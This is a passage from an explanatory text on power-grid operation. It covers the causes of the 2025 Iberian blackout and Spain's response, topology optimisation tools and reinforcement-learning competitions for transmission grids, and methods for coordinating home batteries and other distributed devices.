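These results support the panel's diagnosis, but only narrowly. When the plants regulated voltage, the highest voltage at any of them stayed below the relay limit by only about 0.1 percentage points. Albustami and Taha had also adjusted the model to start with a surplus of reactive power and one plant close to its limit. The real voltage also rose faster than the simulated one. At Granada it climbed by 16–17 kV in about a minute, but the panel's own static models reproduce only 3–4 kV of that rise. Automatic voltage control at the renewable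 plants would very probably have helped, and may well have been enough, but nobody has a model accurate enough to determine how much Spain needed.

### What ordinary controls could fix, and what needed prediction

Most of the faults have well-known remedies. A renewable plant can measure the voltage and adjust its reactive power with a feedback loop like the one on the water tank. Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions* notes that US rules have required this of new technologies such as wind and solar since 2016. A simple automatic switch can connect a shunt reactor when the voltage passes a threshold. Correct relay settings and limits on sudden changes in output need inspection and enforcement more than new technology. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said of voltage control at the report's launch that "it's something we've been able to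 do for decades" (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, 2026).

The operators could not have learned from local feedback that their measures against the oscillations were using up the margin against high voltage. That required predicting the effect of one action on the whole grid, including the relays inside the plants, which the usual security calculations don't do. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations showed the grid met the N-1 rule that morning, but those calculations check flows and voltages on the transmission grid after it has settled. They don't check whether a relay behind a transformer will act within a second.

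Albustami and Taha propose a method to fill this gap. For each possible event, such as the loss of a plant or a sudden fall in its output, a program predicts the voltage at every relay over the next second or so and calculates

K = predicted rise in voltage / remaining margin at the relay

If a relay acts at 110% of nominal voltage and now measures 108.5%, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. An event that would raise the voltage by 2 points gives a K of 1.33 (2 divided by 1.5), and a K of 1 or more is a warning. The program then searches for the smallest set of fast corrections that would keep every relay below its limit.

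The method was tested on 74 events in the model of the blackout, at a point before the plants reduced their output. Full simulation showed that 33 of the events would disconnect further plants. The method flagged all 33, along with 11 harmless ones, and none of the plants it had classified as safe disconnected. Screening took 220 seconds on one processor core, while full simulation of all the events took more than three hours of computing.

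That would have been too slow for the last minute before the blackout, but useful in the ten minutes between the second oscillation and the final rise, when operators could still have reconnected reactors by hand. However, the program needs to know each relay's limit, delay and measuring point, or at least a range for them. Red Eléctrica lacked much of this information, and some plant owners could not supply fault records even after the blackout. A grid like Spain's in 2025 would have needed better measurements before it could use such a program well.

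Earlier warning signs could also be detected without new software. *An uncomfortable truth* (pv magazine, 2026), an opinion article by the consultant Daniel Serrano, lists abnormal voltage swings on 31 January, 22 April and 24 April. Serrano argues that voltage can stay within its formal limits and still change too fast to be secure, so an alarm based only on the voltage level would miss the danger.

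### The recommendations and Spain's response

In its recommendations, which are all voluntary, the panel calls for generators to regulate voltage wherever possible, operators to automate their shunt reactors, and Spain to keep to the 380–420 kV range. It also calls for operators to monitor their reactive power reserves in real time, and for emergency plans to cover rapid voltage changes as well as low frequency. Other recommendations concern relay settings, the ability of small solar systems to stay connected during brief high voltages, and tests every three years of the plants that restart the grid after a blackout.

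Spain changed its main rule on voltage control before the panel had finished. The revised P.O. 7.4, approved on 12 June 2025, allows renewable plants to control voltage and provides payment for plants that follow real-time set points from Red Eléctrica. This layered arrangement is common in industry. The service began on 17 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that 15 GW of renewable capacity had passed the required tests by 30 October, out of 32.5 GW that could take part. A plant that has passed the tests can provide the service but may not be doing so at any given moment.

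Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has kept more gas-fired plants running than would run under the market alone, because they can regulate voltage. This reinforced operation had cost €711 million by April 2026. Acosta reports that the regulator, the CNMC, has since seen less use of gas plants for voltage problems. Batteries can help too, but Spain has few. pv magazine's *Installed BESS capacity in Spain grew by 589% since 2025 blackout* (2026) puts their capacity at 193 MW in April 2026, up from 28 MW a year earlier.

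After the 2025 blackout, attempts to restart the grid from local plants failed in several regions, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. The CNMC warned in October 2026 that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process, as González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. The regulator wants Red Eléctrica to exercise more control over the power stations that restart the grid.

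### The dispute between the grid operator and the generators

Red Eléctrica maintains that it had scheduled enough conventional plants to control the voltage, and its report stresses that P.O. 7.4 required those plants to do so. The large power companies blame Red Eléctrica. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, president of their association, Aelec, says that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and had ignored repeated warnings about voltage.

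Both claims can be true, because better performance from the scheduled plants would have helped and so would scheduling more plants. The panel's findings partly support each side. Several plants missed their targets, and Spain's reactive power resources overall were too small, too slow or badly coordinated. Red Eléctrica's claim that it had scheduled enough plants depends on those plants performing as required, which it checked only afterwards under the old procedure. The panel included members from Red Eléctrica and the CNMC but none from the generating companies, so those companies may be less willing to accept its account.

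Red Eléctrica accuses the regulator, the CNMC, of taking too long to update the procedure. Cani Fernández, who heads the CNMC, denies this and says that the existing means of controlling voltage were sufficient. The panel's report assigns no legal responsibility. *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout* (Cándido) reports that the CNMC has opened 66 cases since 17 April 2026, most of them involving Red Eléctrica and the power companies Endesa, Iberdrola and Naturgy. One case, against the solar company Mercuria Solar, concerns voltage fluctuations in the months before the blackout and could lead to a fine of up to €6 million.

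## Rearranging a transmission grid to relieve overloaded lines

In the minutes before the Spanish blackout, operators reconnected lines to damp oscillations. Grid operators also routinely use switches to relieve overloaded lines. Power divides among all the available routes according to their electrical properties, so operators can't send it down a chosen line, but they can change the routes. A topology action does this by changing which lines and generators connect to each other at a substation. It costs far less than redispatch, which means ordering some power plants to produce more and others less.

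### How a switch moves power

A substation joins lines, generators and customers through metal bars called busbars. Many substations have two, with a switch called a coupler between them. While the coupler is closed, the busbars act as one junction. Opening it splits the substation in two, so that power can pass between the halves only through the rest of the grid. Operators can also switch a whole line on or off. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) notes that most research covers line switching, although splitting substations could give operators much more flexibility.

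Suppose two plants at one substation each send 200 MW to a city over two lines, and each line can carry 250 MW. The longer line has three times the reactance of the shorter one, so the shorter line takes three quarters of the power, 300 MW, and is overloaded.

| Measure | Short line | Long line | Extra cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 MW | 100 MW | None |
| Redispatch | 250 MW | 83 MW | $2,000 |
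| Splitting the substation | 200 MW | 200 MW | Almost none |

To take 50 MW off the short line by redispatch, the operator has to cut the two plants by 67 MW, because a quarter of any cut comes off the long line. A plant in the city has to replace that power at $30 more per megawatt-hour. The operator can instead split the substation by putting one plant and the short line on one busbar, and the other plant and the long line on the other. Each plant then has a line to itself, and neither has to change its output. But if a line fails, its plant loses its only connection. In a larger substation, the operator can avoid this by leaving at least two lines on each busbar.

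*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes switching as virtually free because an operator only has to activate a switch remotely, whereas redispatch can mean extra fuel and compensation for the owners of renewable plants. However, every switching operation causes some wear and carries a small risk of failure or human error, and the paper adds that engineers still disagree about how often equipment can switch without damage.

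### Too many arrangements to try

Each of a substation's six connections can be assigned to either of two busbars, which gives 2⁶ = 64 assignments. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, so only 32 are different. Ten such substations have 32¹⁰ arrangements, or about 10¹⁵. In May 2026 Elia Group, the parent company of the German grid operator 50Hertz, released a program called ToOp. According to ovr.news' *50Hertz Releases Open-Source Grid Management Software* (2026), a summary of a pv magazine article, ToOp uses graphics chips to perform about a billion load flows per second (a load flow calculates the power on every line). Even at that speed, trying every arrangement would take about 13 days for the grid's conditions at a single moment, without considering any line failures.

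Large substations have many more possible arrangements, because each extra connection doubles the number. A substation with 17 connections has 65,536. Planning for a whole day multiplies the choices again, because the best arrangement for the morning may overload a line in the evening.

Conventional optimisers handle this combination of yes-or-no choices and non-linear power flows poorly. Van der Sar and colleagues found that many published methods for splitting substations are slow, cover only a few substations, use the DC approximation or treat each moment separately. Operators mostly rely on arrangements they know from experience.

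### Learning to Run a Power Network

In 2019 the French transmission system operator, RTE, began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to test whether reinforcement learning could help. Each entry is a program, called an agent, that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the line flows, generation, demand and current grid arrangement, and it may change one substation and one line. After a substation or line is switched, it cannot be switched again for some time.

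If a line stays above its limit for too long, the simulator disconnects it, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The run ends if any plant or customer loses its connection or the network splits into separate parts. The basic measure of success is survival, the share of the planned time that the grid keeps running. Later rounds added other aims. In 2021, an agent that was about to fail gained points for warning a human operator in time and naming the right area, and lost points otherwise. The number of warnings was limited so that the agent could not warn all the time.

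| Round | Challenge | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations for a month | Two winners: one used only learning, the other also simulated its best proposals |
| 2020, spring | 36 substations, planned maintenance | A neural network chose substation arrangements, and a rule reconnected lines |
| 2020, summer | 36 substations with sudden line failures, and 118 with more renewable power | A neural network proposed actions, and a simulation selected one |
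| 2021 | 36 substations, with warnings to operators | Rules, learned proposals and emergency redispatch |
| 2022 | Less than 3% fossil-fuel power | Learned tree search with an optimiser for redispatch |
| 2023 | Same as 2022 | Learning in stages with an optimiser for redispatch |

Most of the successful agents from 2020 onward have a similar structure. While every line is below a warning level, the agent does nothing or returns the grid to its normal arrangement. It reconnects lines by a fixed rule. When a line approaches its limit, a neural network picks promising actions from a shortlist, and the agent simulates each one to see which leaves the lowest loading. If none is good enough, the agent uses redispatch.

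Some teams placed highly without relying on learning. In 2021 the second-placed team handled overloads by simulating all 208 actions on a shortlist and taking the best. The runners-up in 2022 searched 314 actions by brute force after their experiments with reinforcement learning had failed to do better, and the third-placed team used 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions with redispatch. A good shortlist and a simulator therefore account for much of the success, although the winners in both years used learning. The agents could also test their actions in the same software that determined what happened next. Real operators lack this advantage because their models always differ somewhat from the grid.

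Good scores on small grids could also be misleading. An agent from 2021, developed outside the competitions, completed 96.5% of one-week runs on a 14-substation grid by rearranging only three substations, according to Van der Sar and colleagues. The competitions were easier than real operation because agents did not have to keep the grid N-1 secure (able to withstand the loss of any single element), though some rounds included surprise failures. The simulator also handled voltage and the balance between supply and demand.

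### Larger grids and divided control

The competition entries used different inputs and shortlists, which made it hard to tell which method was better. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues built RL2Grid with grid operators to provide a common test. It uses RTE's simulator and contains 39 tasks on grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations, 32 of them about topology and seven about redispatch and curtailment (reducing the output of renewable plants). The larger grids include substations with more than 65,000 arrangements. At each step, the agent receives the reward

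R = α · R_survive + β · R_overload + η · R_cost

where R_survive is positive as long as the grid is running, R_overload falls as lines approach or exceed their limits, and R_cost is a penalty for redispatch and energy losses. The weights α, β and η determine how much each part counts. A high α, for instance, makes the agent accept expensive redispatch to keep the grid running a little longer.

*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divided control among several agents, each responsible for one area. This is more realistic because large grids have several operators or control areas. On the 118-substation grid, one agent had 65,706 topology actions to choose from and another had 52. The table gives average survival on two years of test data.

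| Controller | Topology actions, 14 substations | Redispatch and curtailment, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 18% | 29% |
| One agent that sees the whole grid | 38% | 67% |
| Several agents, best method | 79% | 58% |
| Several agents trained with safety limits | 4–19% | Not reported |

A run on the small grid lasts four weeks, so 79% survival means the grid typically fails after about 22 days. That is far better than doing nothing, but unacceptable for a real grid. The comparison with a real grid is somewhat unfair to the agents, since an operator whose topology actions failed would use redispatch, which was not available to these agents.

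Dividing control among several agents helped on the small grid and hurt on the large one, but the two grids also involved different kinds of task. For redispatch, even the divided version had one agent adjusting the conventional plants across the whole grid. The undivided version, with a single agent, overtook the others only after training for much longer, about 10 million steps.

The method that reached 79% on the small grid failed with topology actions on the 118-substation grid. A single agent that saw the whole grid had also failed there in the RL2Grid tests, so divided control can't be the only reason. Marchesini and colleagues give several explanations. Useful sequences of actions are so rare among tens of thousands of options that an agent seldom finds one by trial and error. An action that relieves lines in one area often overloads a distant line, and the agent responsible may not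 see the overload or may be penalized for it much later. Some early mistakes are irreversible because the grid may collapse before a disconnected line can be reconnected.

A rule that helps a single controller can make several controllers perform worse together. Competition entries commonly leave the grid alone until a line nears its limit, and this rule helped with redispatch. But when it was added to topology control by several agents, survival on the 14-substation grid dropped to about 20%, probably because the agents had fewer chances to practise acting together. Training with explicit safety limits also reduced survival. Agents trained this way showed promising results in staying within the limits, but they kept the grid running only slightly longer than taking no action at all, or for less time.

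The simulator solves the full alternating-current (AC) equations, so it is more realistic than the usual DC approximation. But it has no explicit N-1 rule, and it leaves out the fast behaviour of inverters and protective relays, so a cascade like the one in Spain could not occur in it. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that an agent could safely switch lines on a real grid.

### GridOptions at TenneT

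TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has introduced topology optimisation in its control room to advise operators. It started with a part of its 110 kV grid where cheap land attracts solar parks and the lines have little spare capacity. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations.

TenneT checks the security of the grid several times before and during each day. This process starts the evening before, when operators have forecasts for the whole of the next day and can wait about an hour for advice. GridOptions proposes plans that specify the arrangement for each time step. It tries to keep five quantities low:

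- the highest line loading in normal operation
- the highest line loading after a single failure
- the number of times the arrangement changes
- the number of open couplers
- the number of switching operations at each change

These aims conflict, because lower loading often requires more switching. The program therefore looks for a varied set of good plans and leaves the choice to the operator. It works in five steps.

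1. It calculates the line loadings for every permitted arrangement and time step, including after each single failure, with the DC approximation. A permitted arrangement has at most three open couplers and at least two lines or transformers on each busbar, and no single failure may split the network.
2. From the arrangements that stay within the limits, it keeps those that do so for the longest stretches of the day.
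3. It combines these into plans for the whole day. Each change from one time step to the next has a cost, which is a weighted sum of the five quantities, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest sequence. The program repeats this with many random sets of weights.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, which usually leaves 20 to 30.
5. TenneT's regular grid software recalculates these plans with the full AC equations.

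Without the grouping, the list could fill up with near copies of one plan. If maintenance then ruled out a substation they all used, the operator would have nothing left to choose from.

Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. On one day, switching two substations in the morning relieved the overloads in several later hours. They also say the plans were clearly better than those operators usually considered, but give no figures for that comparison. All the evidence comes from TenneT and its partners, who left a test over many congested days to a later article.

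The first version did not use machine learning, but its developers listed machine learning as a way to speed it up later. This may have changed, since LF Energy (2026), a case study from an open-source organisation, mentions machine-learning-driven topology optimisation among TenneT's current measures.

### What operators accept

The version of GridOptions that TenneT first deployed checked a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's new forecast, although the tool could calculate new plans daily. The team ran the wider search separately on past days and updated the list about once a month, after going through the new plans with operators. They did this partly because of computing time and partly because operators have to understand a new plan thoroughly before they can use it, and a new set every day would have overloaded them.

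When the grid allows it, the operators prefer to keep all couplers closed, which is the normal arrangement. They also asked for the screens to show which switches cannot be operated remotely, since somebody would have to travel to the substation to operate them. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Elia Group, TenneT and a German research centre turned such preferences into constraints for the optimiser. The team showed operators proposed arrangements and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The approach in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) is more interactive, with experts steering the search through a prototype interface.

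Both methods treat a rejection as information about the grid that the model lacked. This is often right, because an experienced operator may know that a switch is unreliable or that a crew is working nearby. But some rejections may come from habit, and a rule based on habit would hide good plans from every later user of the tool. Recording the reason for each rule and reviewing it from time to time would help.

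In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, Koster (2025) writes that operators receive recommendations from the tool but cannot discuss or refine them with it. Koster also found that operators already had to combine information from many separate systems, so another screen adds to their work even if its advice is good.

### An exact search

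In June 2026 a team from TenneT, the software company Artelys and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam published a method that finds every best trade-off among plans for a day, within set limits on switching and open couplers. Their paper, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), compares plans on four measures: the highest loading after any single failure, the largest number of open couplers, the number of changes during the day, and the hours spent outside the normal arrangement. A plan is one of the best trade-offs, together called the Pareto front, if no other plan is better on one measure without being worse on another.

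Their method divides the day into blocks of consecutive hours with the same arrangement. For a block B, the lowest achievable peak loading is

L(B) = min over arrangements g of [ max over hours t in B of L(g, t) ]

where L(g, t) is the highest line loading after the worst single failure in hour t with arrangement g. A plan's peak is the highest L(B) among its blocks. Suppose a short day has three hours and three possible arrangements, with these invented loadings:

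| Arrangement | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 120% | 130% |
| A | 105% | 95% | 110% |
| B | 115% | 105% | 85% |

With no change during the day, the best plan uses A throughout and peaks at 110%. With one change, the lowest possible peak is 105%, reached for instance by using the normal arrangement in the first hour and B afterwards. With two changes, using each arrangement in its best hour lowers the peak to 95%. An operator can therefore see that avoiding an overload takes two changes.

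Ranking plans by a weighted sum of aims can miss the middle plan. If each change counts as w percentage points of loading, the totals for no changes, one change and two changes are 110, 105 + w and 95 + 2w. The one-change plan beats the no-change plan only if w is below 5, and beats the two-change plan only if w is above 10, so no weight gives it the lowest total. GridOptions uses weighted sums, but reduces this risk by keeping several of the best plans for each set of weights.

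Grouping consecutive hours into blocks that each use one arrangement makes the problem much smaller. On the test day, each hour had between 19,590 and 39,180 available arrangements, so choosing one for each hour separately would give about 10¹⁰⁶ possible plans. But 24 hours contain only 300 possible blocks, and with up to five changes there are only 44,552 ways to divide the day. For each block, the program needs only the arrangement with the lowest peak for each permitted number of open couplers. It also has to consider which blocks could use the normal arrangement, which multiplies the work by a modest factor.

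Groeneveld and colleagues tested the method on one very congested day, when a single failure in the normal arrangement would have caused loadings of up to 144%. Once the load flows were available, the program found the whole front in under three minutes. The front contained 83 trade-offs, which more than 163 million plans could achieve. One plan had a peak loading of about 80%, with five changes and up to three open couplers. Others stayed below 100% with a single change. But every plan without overloads kept the grid out of its normal arrangement all day, which operators would rather avoid.

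For comparison, the team ran an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates good plans. Each run had 30 minutes, and the team tried different settings and random starting points. With the best settings, the algorithm found nine of the 83 trade-offs, and it never found a plan without overloads. An operator with only those results might have concluded that switching couldn't solve the problem and paid for redispatch. Learned methods could also miss good plans, and they usually have no exact answer to compare with. The team did not compare GridOptions with the exact method, so it is unclear how many good plans it misses.

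The result covers a single day and assumes the forecast is certain. It also relies on the DC approximation, so some of the plans might overload a line or cause voltage problems in a full AC calculation. Calculating the load flows for all 252,094 arrangements beforehand takes substantial time. The method also can't minimise the number of switching operations at each change, one of GridOptions' five aims, because that number depends on two successive blocks together. An evolutionary algorithm can easily include this aim.

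### What holds the tools back

Britain's system operator, NESO, reviewed other operators' progress in *Network Topology Optimisation*, written with the consultancy EY, the research institute EPRI and Imperial College London. The report draws on published work and interviews with six vendors and nine grid operators. It found partial tools in use at 13 operators, but concluded that current tools are used only in test environments or to give control rooms limited support. None could handle line overloads, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. This fits TenneT's experience, since GridOptions advises operators about one kind of problem in one part of the grid.

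The possible savings are large enough to justify more work. Balancing the British grid cost £2,506 million in 2023/24. Operators already use one planned switching action at a time, or occasionally two. NESO estimates that considering two or three could save a further 1–3%, or up to about £75 million a year. It mentions a North American tool that saved $100 million in congestion costs, but does not give the period or the baseline. Studies by European universities suggest that topology optimisation could cut congestion costs by up to half, but the methods are slow to run and need more simultaneous switching than a control room could carry out.

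NESO considers DC calculations fast enough for line overloads, and it considers a final AC check a mature technique. Full AC calculations take about 18 times as long on a grid the size of Britain's, which makes them too slow to guide the search within or between days. Because the DC approximation leaves out voltage, a tool that searches with it can't look for arrangements that improve voltage and can only reject those with bad voltage at the final AC check.

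LF Energy reports that TenneT's calculations for the European intraday security process used to take longer than the interval they were meant to cover. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 TenneT deployed a new platform that runs its standard security calculations at least ten times faster. This should make it easier to check more plans closer to real time, although neither source gives results for topology optimisation.

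Software integration is a more immediate problem for most operators. NESO found that vendors often keep a separate copy of the grid model because their tools don't connect fully to the systems that monitor and control the grid. If a line is out for repairs and the copy still includes it, the tool may recommend a plan that overloads another line. Staff therefore have to prepare data, run the tool, check its answer and pass it on to the control room. Under its proposed programme, NESO aims to have a DC tool covering all of Britain by March 2028 and a full system, including voltage and stability, by April 2036. NESO estimates that full automation would cost £50–100 million.

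NESO also found that operators are not apprehensive about AI if it helps with their work. Viebahn and colleagues are more cautious. They write that operators are used to software that identifies problems and may not trust software that proposes solutions. The two accounts may differ because they address different questions, as an operator who welcomes a tool in an interview commits to much less than one who opens a coupler on its advice.

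For line overloads in a region the size of TenneT's, the main obstacle is now checking a plan against an up-to-date model of the grid before conditions change. To do this, most operators need better software integration first and faster AC calculations second. Search is less of a problem at this scale, because the exact method finds more good plans in three minutes than an operator could compare in a day. It becomes the main obstacle again on a national grid with hundreds of substations, where neither exact methods nor learned agents have been shown to work. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations (2026)* suggests that a small set of arrangements may come close to the best result, which would make both searching and checking easier. A small set would also suit operators, who need time to understand each new arrangement.

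## Coordinating many small devices and separate operators

TenneT owns the substations that its planning tool rearranges, but home batteries, electric cars and heat pumps belong to millions of people, who want a low bill, a charged car and a warm house. Each device measures its own state and perhaps the voltage at its connection. The national operator sees total demand, and the local network company usually knows little about what is happening in any one street.

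Companies called aggregators control many customers' devices together as a "virtual power plant" and sell their combined power. According to pv magazine USA's *Ohm Analytics 2025 VPP market report reveals 21% growth in overall capacity* (2026), US programmes of this kind had more than 38 GW enrolled, though 45% were still pilots. AEMO operates Australia's main electricity market. Its *Project EDGE Final Report* (2023) forecasts that by 2050, coordinated batteries on local networks, including those in cars, may supply almost half of the capacity in that market that can be called on at will.

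### Ten thousand batteries and one price

Suppose 10,000 homes each have a 5 kW battery, with software that discharges it when the electricity price passes a certain level. All the batteries then start together and add 50 MW to the grid. This size is realistic, since *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak* (Parkinson, 2026) reports on a heatwave response that would have totalled 35 MW if each home had supplied 5 kW.

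When all 10,000 batteries respond to the same price, they supply 50 MW, even if the national grid needs only 30 MW. The operator can't use a single price to turn on 6,000 of them and leave the rest idle. When it lowers the price again, all 10,000 stop and the shortage returns. AEMO warns that uncoordinated storage could cause large swings of this kind in the balance between supply and demand.

The local effect depends on where the batteries are. Suppose two streets each have 100 homes and a transformer rated at 200 kW. The homes on each street use a total of 150 kW in the evening and 50 kW late at night.

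| Time | Street with 20 batteries | Street with 80 batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, batteries idle | 150 kW in | 150 kW in |
| Evening, high price, batteries discharging | 50 kW in | 250 kW out |
| Night, low price, batteries charging | 150 kW in | 450 kW in |

In the evening the high price reduces the load on the first street's transformer but overloads the second's by 25%. At night the second transformer carries more than twice its rating. Random start delays would make the 50 MW step more gradual, but the second transformer would still overload once most of the batteries were running. Identical local rules can make thousands of small devices act like a single large one, as the rooftop solar inverters did when they switched off during the Iberian blackout.

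### Optimising everything centrally

One computer could choose the power of every battery. This is the same kind of problem as power plant dispatch, with limits for every device and every local transformer. On the second street at night, for example, the batteries may draw at most 150 kW together, so the computer would spread their charging over more hours.

The computer needs data on each battery's size and charge, each owner's plans and the wiring of every street. With this data, any plan that solves the problem stays within all the limits, as far as the model and the forecasts are right. As in dispatch, the solver can also prove that a plan is the cheapest if the problem is linear, but it usually can't when the problem includes the full alternating-current equations.

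If a million devices each need a decision every 15 minutes, the system has to make 96 million decisions a day and deliver the instructions in time. Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026), in *GradMAP*, consider central dispatch increasingly impractical as the number of devices grows, because of the computing and communication it requires. They also say that a single learned controller for all the devices would raise privacy and autonomy problems for their owners.

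A common compromise uses layers. Each aggregator tells the grid operator what range of total power its devices can deliver. The operator optimises over these ranges and assigns each aggregator a total, which the aggregator divides among its devices. This makes the central problem much smaller, but the range is hard to work out because it depends on the weather, how full each battery is and which parts of the local network are close to their limits. An aggregator that has promised 50 MW may find that it can't deliver it without overloading a local transformer.

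### Exchanging prices until the plans agree

Owners can keep most of their information private if their devices negotiate with a coordinator. The coordinator sets a price for something scarce, such as transformer capacity, and each device sends back its best plan at that price. If the plans together exceed what is available, the coordinator raises the price and the devices send new plans. They act only once the combined plans fit within the limit.

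In symbols, device i chooses the power xᵢ that minimises fᵢ(xᵢ) + λ · xᵢ, and the coordinator then updates the price:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α · (Σ xᵢ − C))

Here fᵢ is the owner's private cost, λ is the price, C is the capacity to be shared, and α sets how far the price moves in each round.

In the second street, 80 batteries have to share 150 kW at night. Suppose that charging at x kW instead of 5 kW for an hour is an inconvenience worth (5 − x)²/2 pence to each owner. The best reply to a price of λ pence per kilowatt is then x = 5 − λ. With α at 0.01, the negotiation goes like this:

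| Round | Price (pence per kW) | Plan of each battery (kW) | Total (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 400 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 200 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 160 |
| 4 | 3.10 | 1.90 | 152 |
| 5 | 3.12 | 1.88 | 150.4 |

The coordinator has seen only the plans, but these still reveal some private information. A car's charging plan, for example, can suggest when its owner is out. If each further cut in power does more harm than the last, and the price changes in small enough steps, the negotiation converges to the plan that a central optimiser would choose.

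The guarantee applies only once the process has converged. In round 5 the street is still slightly over its limit, and if the coordinator ran out of time in round 2, the street would be 50 kW over. With α at 0.03, the total swings above and below 150 kW and never settles. The convergence proof also does not hold for devices that can only be on or off.

The method also relies on inconvenience growing faster than the cut. If every kilowatt of delay inconvenienced the owners equally, each battery would jump from 5 kW to zero at one particular price, and the street would swing between 400 kW and nothing, as in the original example. The usual fix is to add a penalty for moving far from the previous plan, but older planning software often can't handle this extra term without expensive changes. Zhou and colleagues also list heavy communication, slow convergence and numerical instability among the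 weaknesses of these methods.

Most working schemes therefore use simpler prices. National Grid's ConnectedSolutions+, a US programme launched in late 2025, was the first to pay extra for devices on overstretched local lines, according to pv magazine USA. In one of the simulated markets in *PowerMarketJax* (2026), aggregators offer battery power on a Swiss local network with 129 connection points. If they offer enough, the network operator uses optimisation to buy the cheapest combination that keeps the voltage and one congested line within limits.

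### Learning to act on local readings

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each device has its own policy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Networks* (2024), a survey, describes the usual arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the agents share a neural network called a critic, which estimates how much total reward follows from each action. In operation, each device acts on its own policy without the critic.

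The devices need to send or receive little or no information while running, so a broken internet connection need not stop them. Training, however, requires a simulator with a model of the local network and realistic household data, which is much of what a central optimiser would need.

The devices' combined actions may exceed what the network can carry. In the second street, a battery could learn that low voltage at night means its neighbours are charging, and slow its own charging. Engineers can only test whether 80 batteries with such habits stay below 150 kW together. On transmission grids, dividing control among several agents helped in some of the tests by Marchesini and colleagues and hurt in others.

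*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) compares learned agents with a central optimiser that has full knowledge of the simulated network. The agents controlled voltage about as well as the optimiser, with violations in 0.05% of test cases and a largest reported deviation of 0.4% of nominal voltage. If each case represented 15 minutes, that would be about 18 violations a year. Deviations this small would probably do no harm, but the figures cover only conditions the simulator can produce, and deviations could be larger in other conditions.

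### GradMAP and the SAGEflex project

A research group at Oxford is working on this gap in its SAGEflex project, funded by ARIA, a British research funding agency. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, grid operators and aggregators have not adopted multi-agent reinforcement learning because it lacks safety guarantees. The project aims to build a series of test problems, a software platform for training and comparing agents, and a connection to the safety checks that ARIA's programme is developing. Its main result so far is GradMAP, a faster way of training the agents.

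GradMAP puts the network's limits into the quantity that training minimises:

L = E[ cost + λ_V · V + other penalties ]

V measures how far voltages stray outside their permitted range, λ_V is the weight on that penalty, and the other penalties cover the devices' own limits. After each round of training, the program raises λ_V in proportion to the remaining violations. This is the same as the coordinator's price rule, but it is used only during training.

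To reduce V, the program has to know how each device's power affects the voltages. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds this out by trial and error. Zhou and colleagues calculate it from the alternating-current equations instead. Their solver finds the voltages v by repeating the calculation v = Φ(v, s) until the answer stops changing, where s is the power drawn or supplied at each point. For a single voltage, the effect of a small change in s is then

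dv/ds = (∂Φ/∂s) / (1 − ∂Φ/∂v)

and a whole network needs the matrix version. The formula spares the program from tracing the effect back through every repetition. It is still slow to evaluate, so GradMAP uses each result for 80 small updates of the policies. A penalty keeps the new actions close to those for which the result was calculated, because it becomes unreliable further away.

The largest test was a simulation in which 1,000 agents controlled 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators on a standard test network with 123 connection points. Each agent had its own small neural network with eight inputs, including the time, the state of its device, the electricity prices and the local voltage. The simulation used recorded household demand and a real British tariff. The agents were trained on a year of data and tested on the following January.

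On one test day, they compared agents trained with and without the voltage penalty.

| Training | Worst voltage violation | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|
| Without the voltage penalty | 3.62% of nominal | $4,452 |
| With the voltage penalty | 0.95% of nominal | $4,724 |

The penalty reduced the voltage violation by about three quarters and raised the cost by 6%. The voltage still went outside its permitted range, so GradMAP doesn't meet the requirement to act within hard limits. The method also doesn't determine which owners should pay the extra $272, because it minimises the total cost for all homes.

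Over the 31 test days, GradMAP cost about 12% less than a baseline in which batteries stayed idle, heat pumps held a fixed temperature and generators always ran at full power. That baseline is easy to beat, and GradMAP's results against other learning methods are more impressive. It had the lowest cost and some of the smallest violations, and it trained in 15 minutes on one graphics card, three to five times faster than its closest competitor. One standard method failed to learn the task with 1,000 agents, and another needed too much computing power to test.

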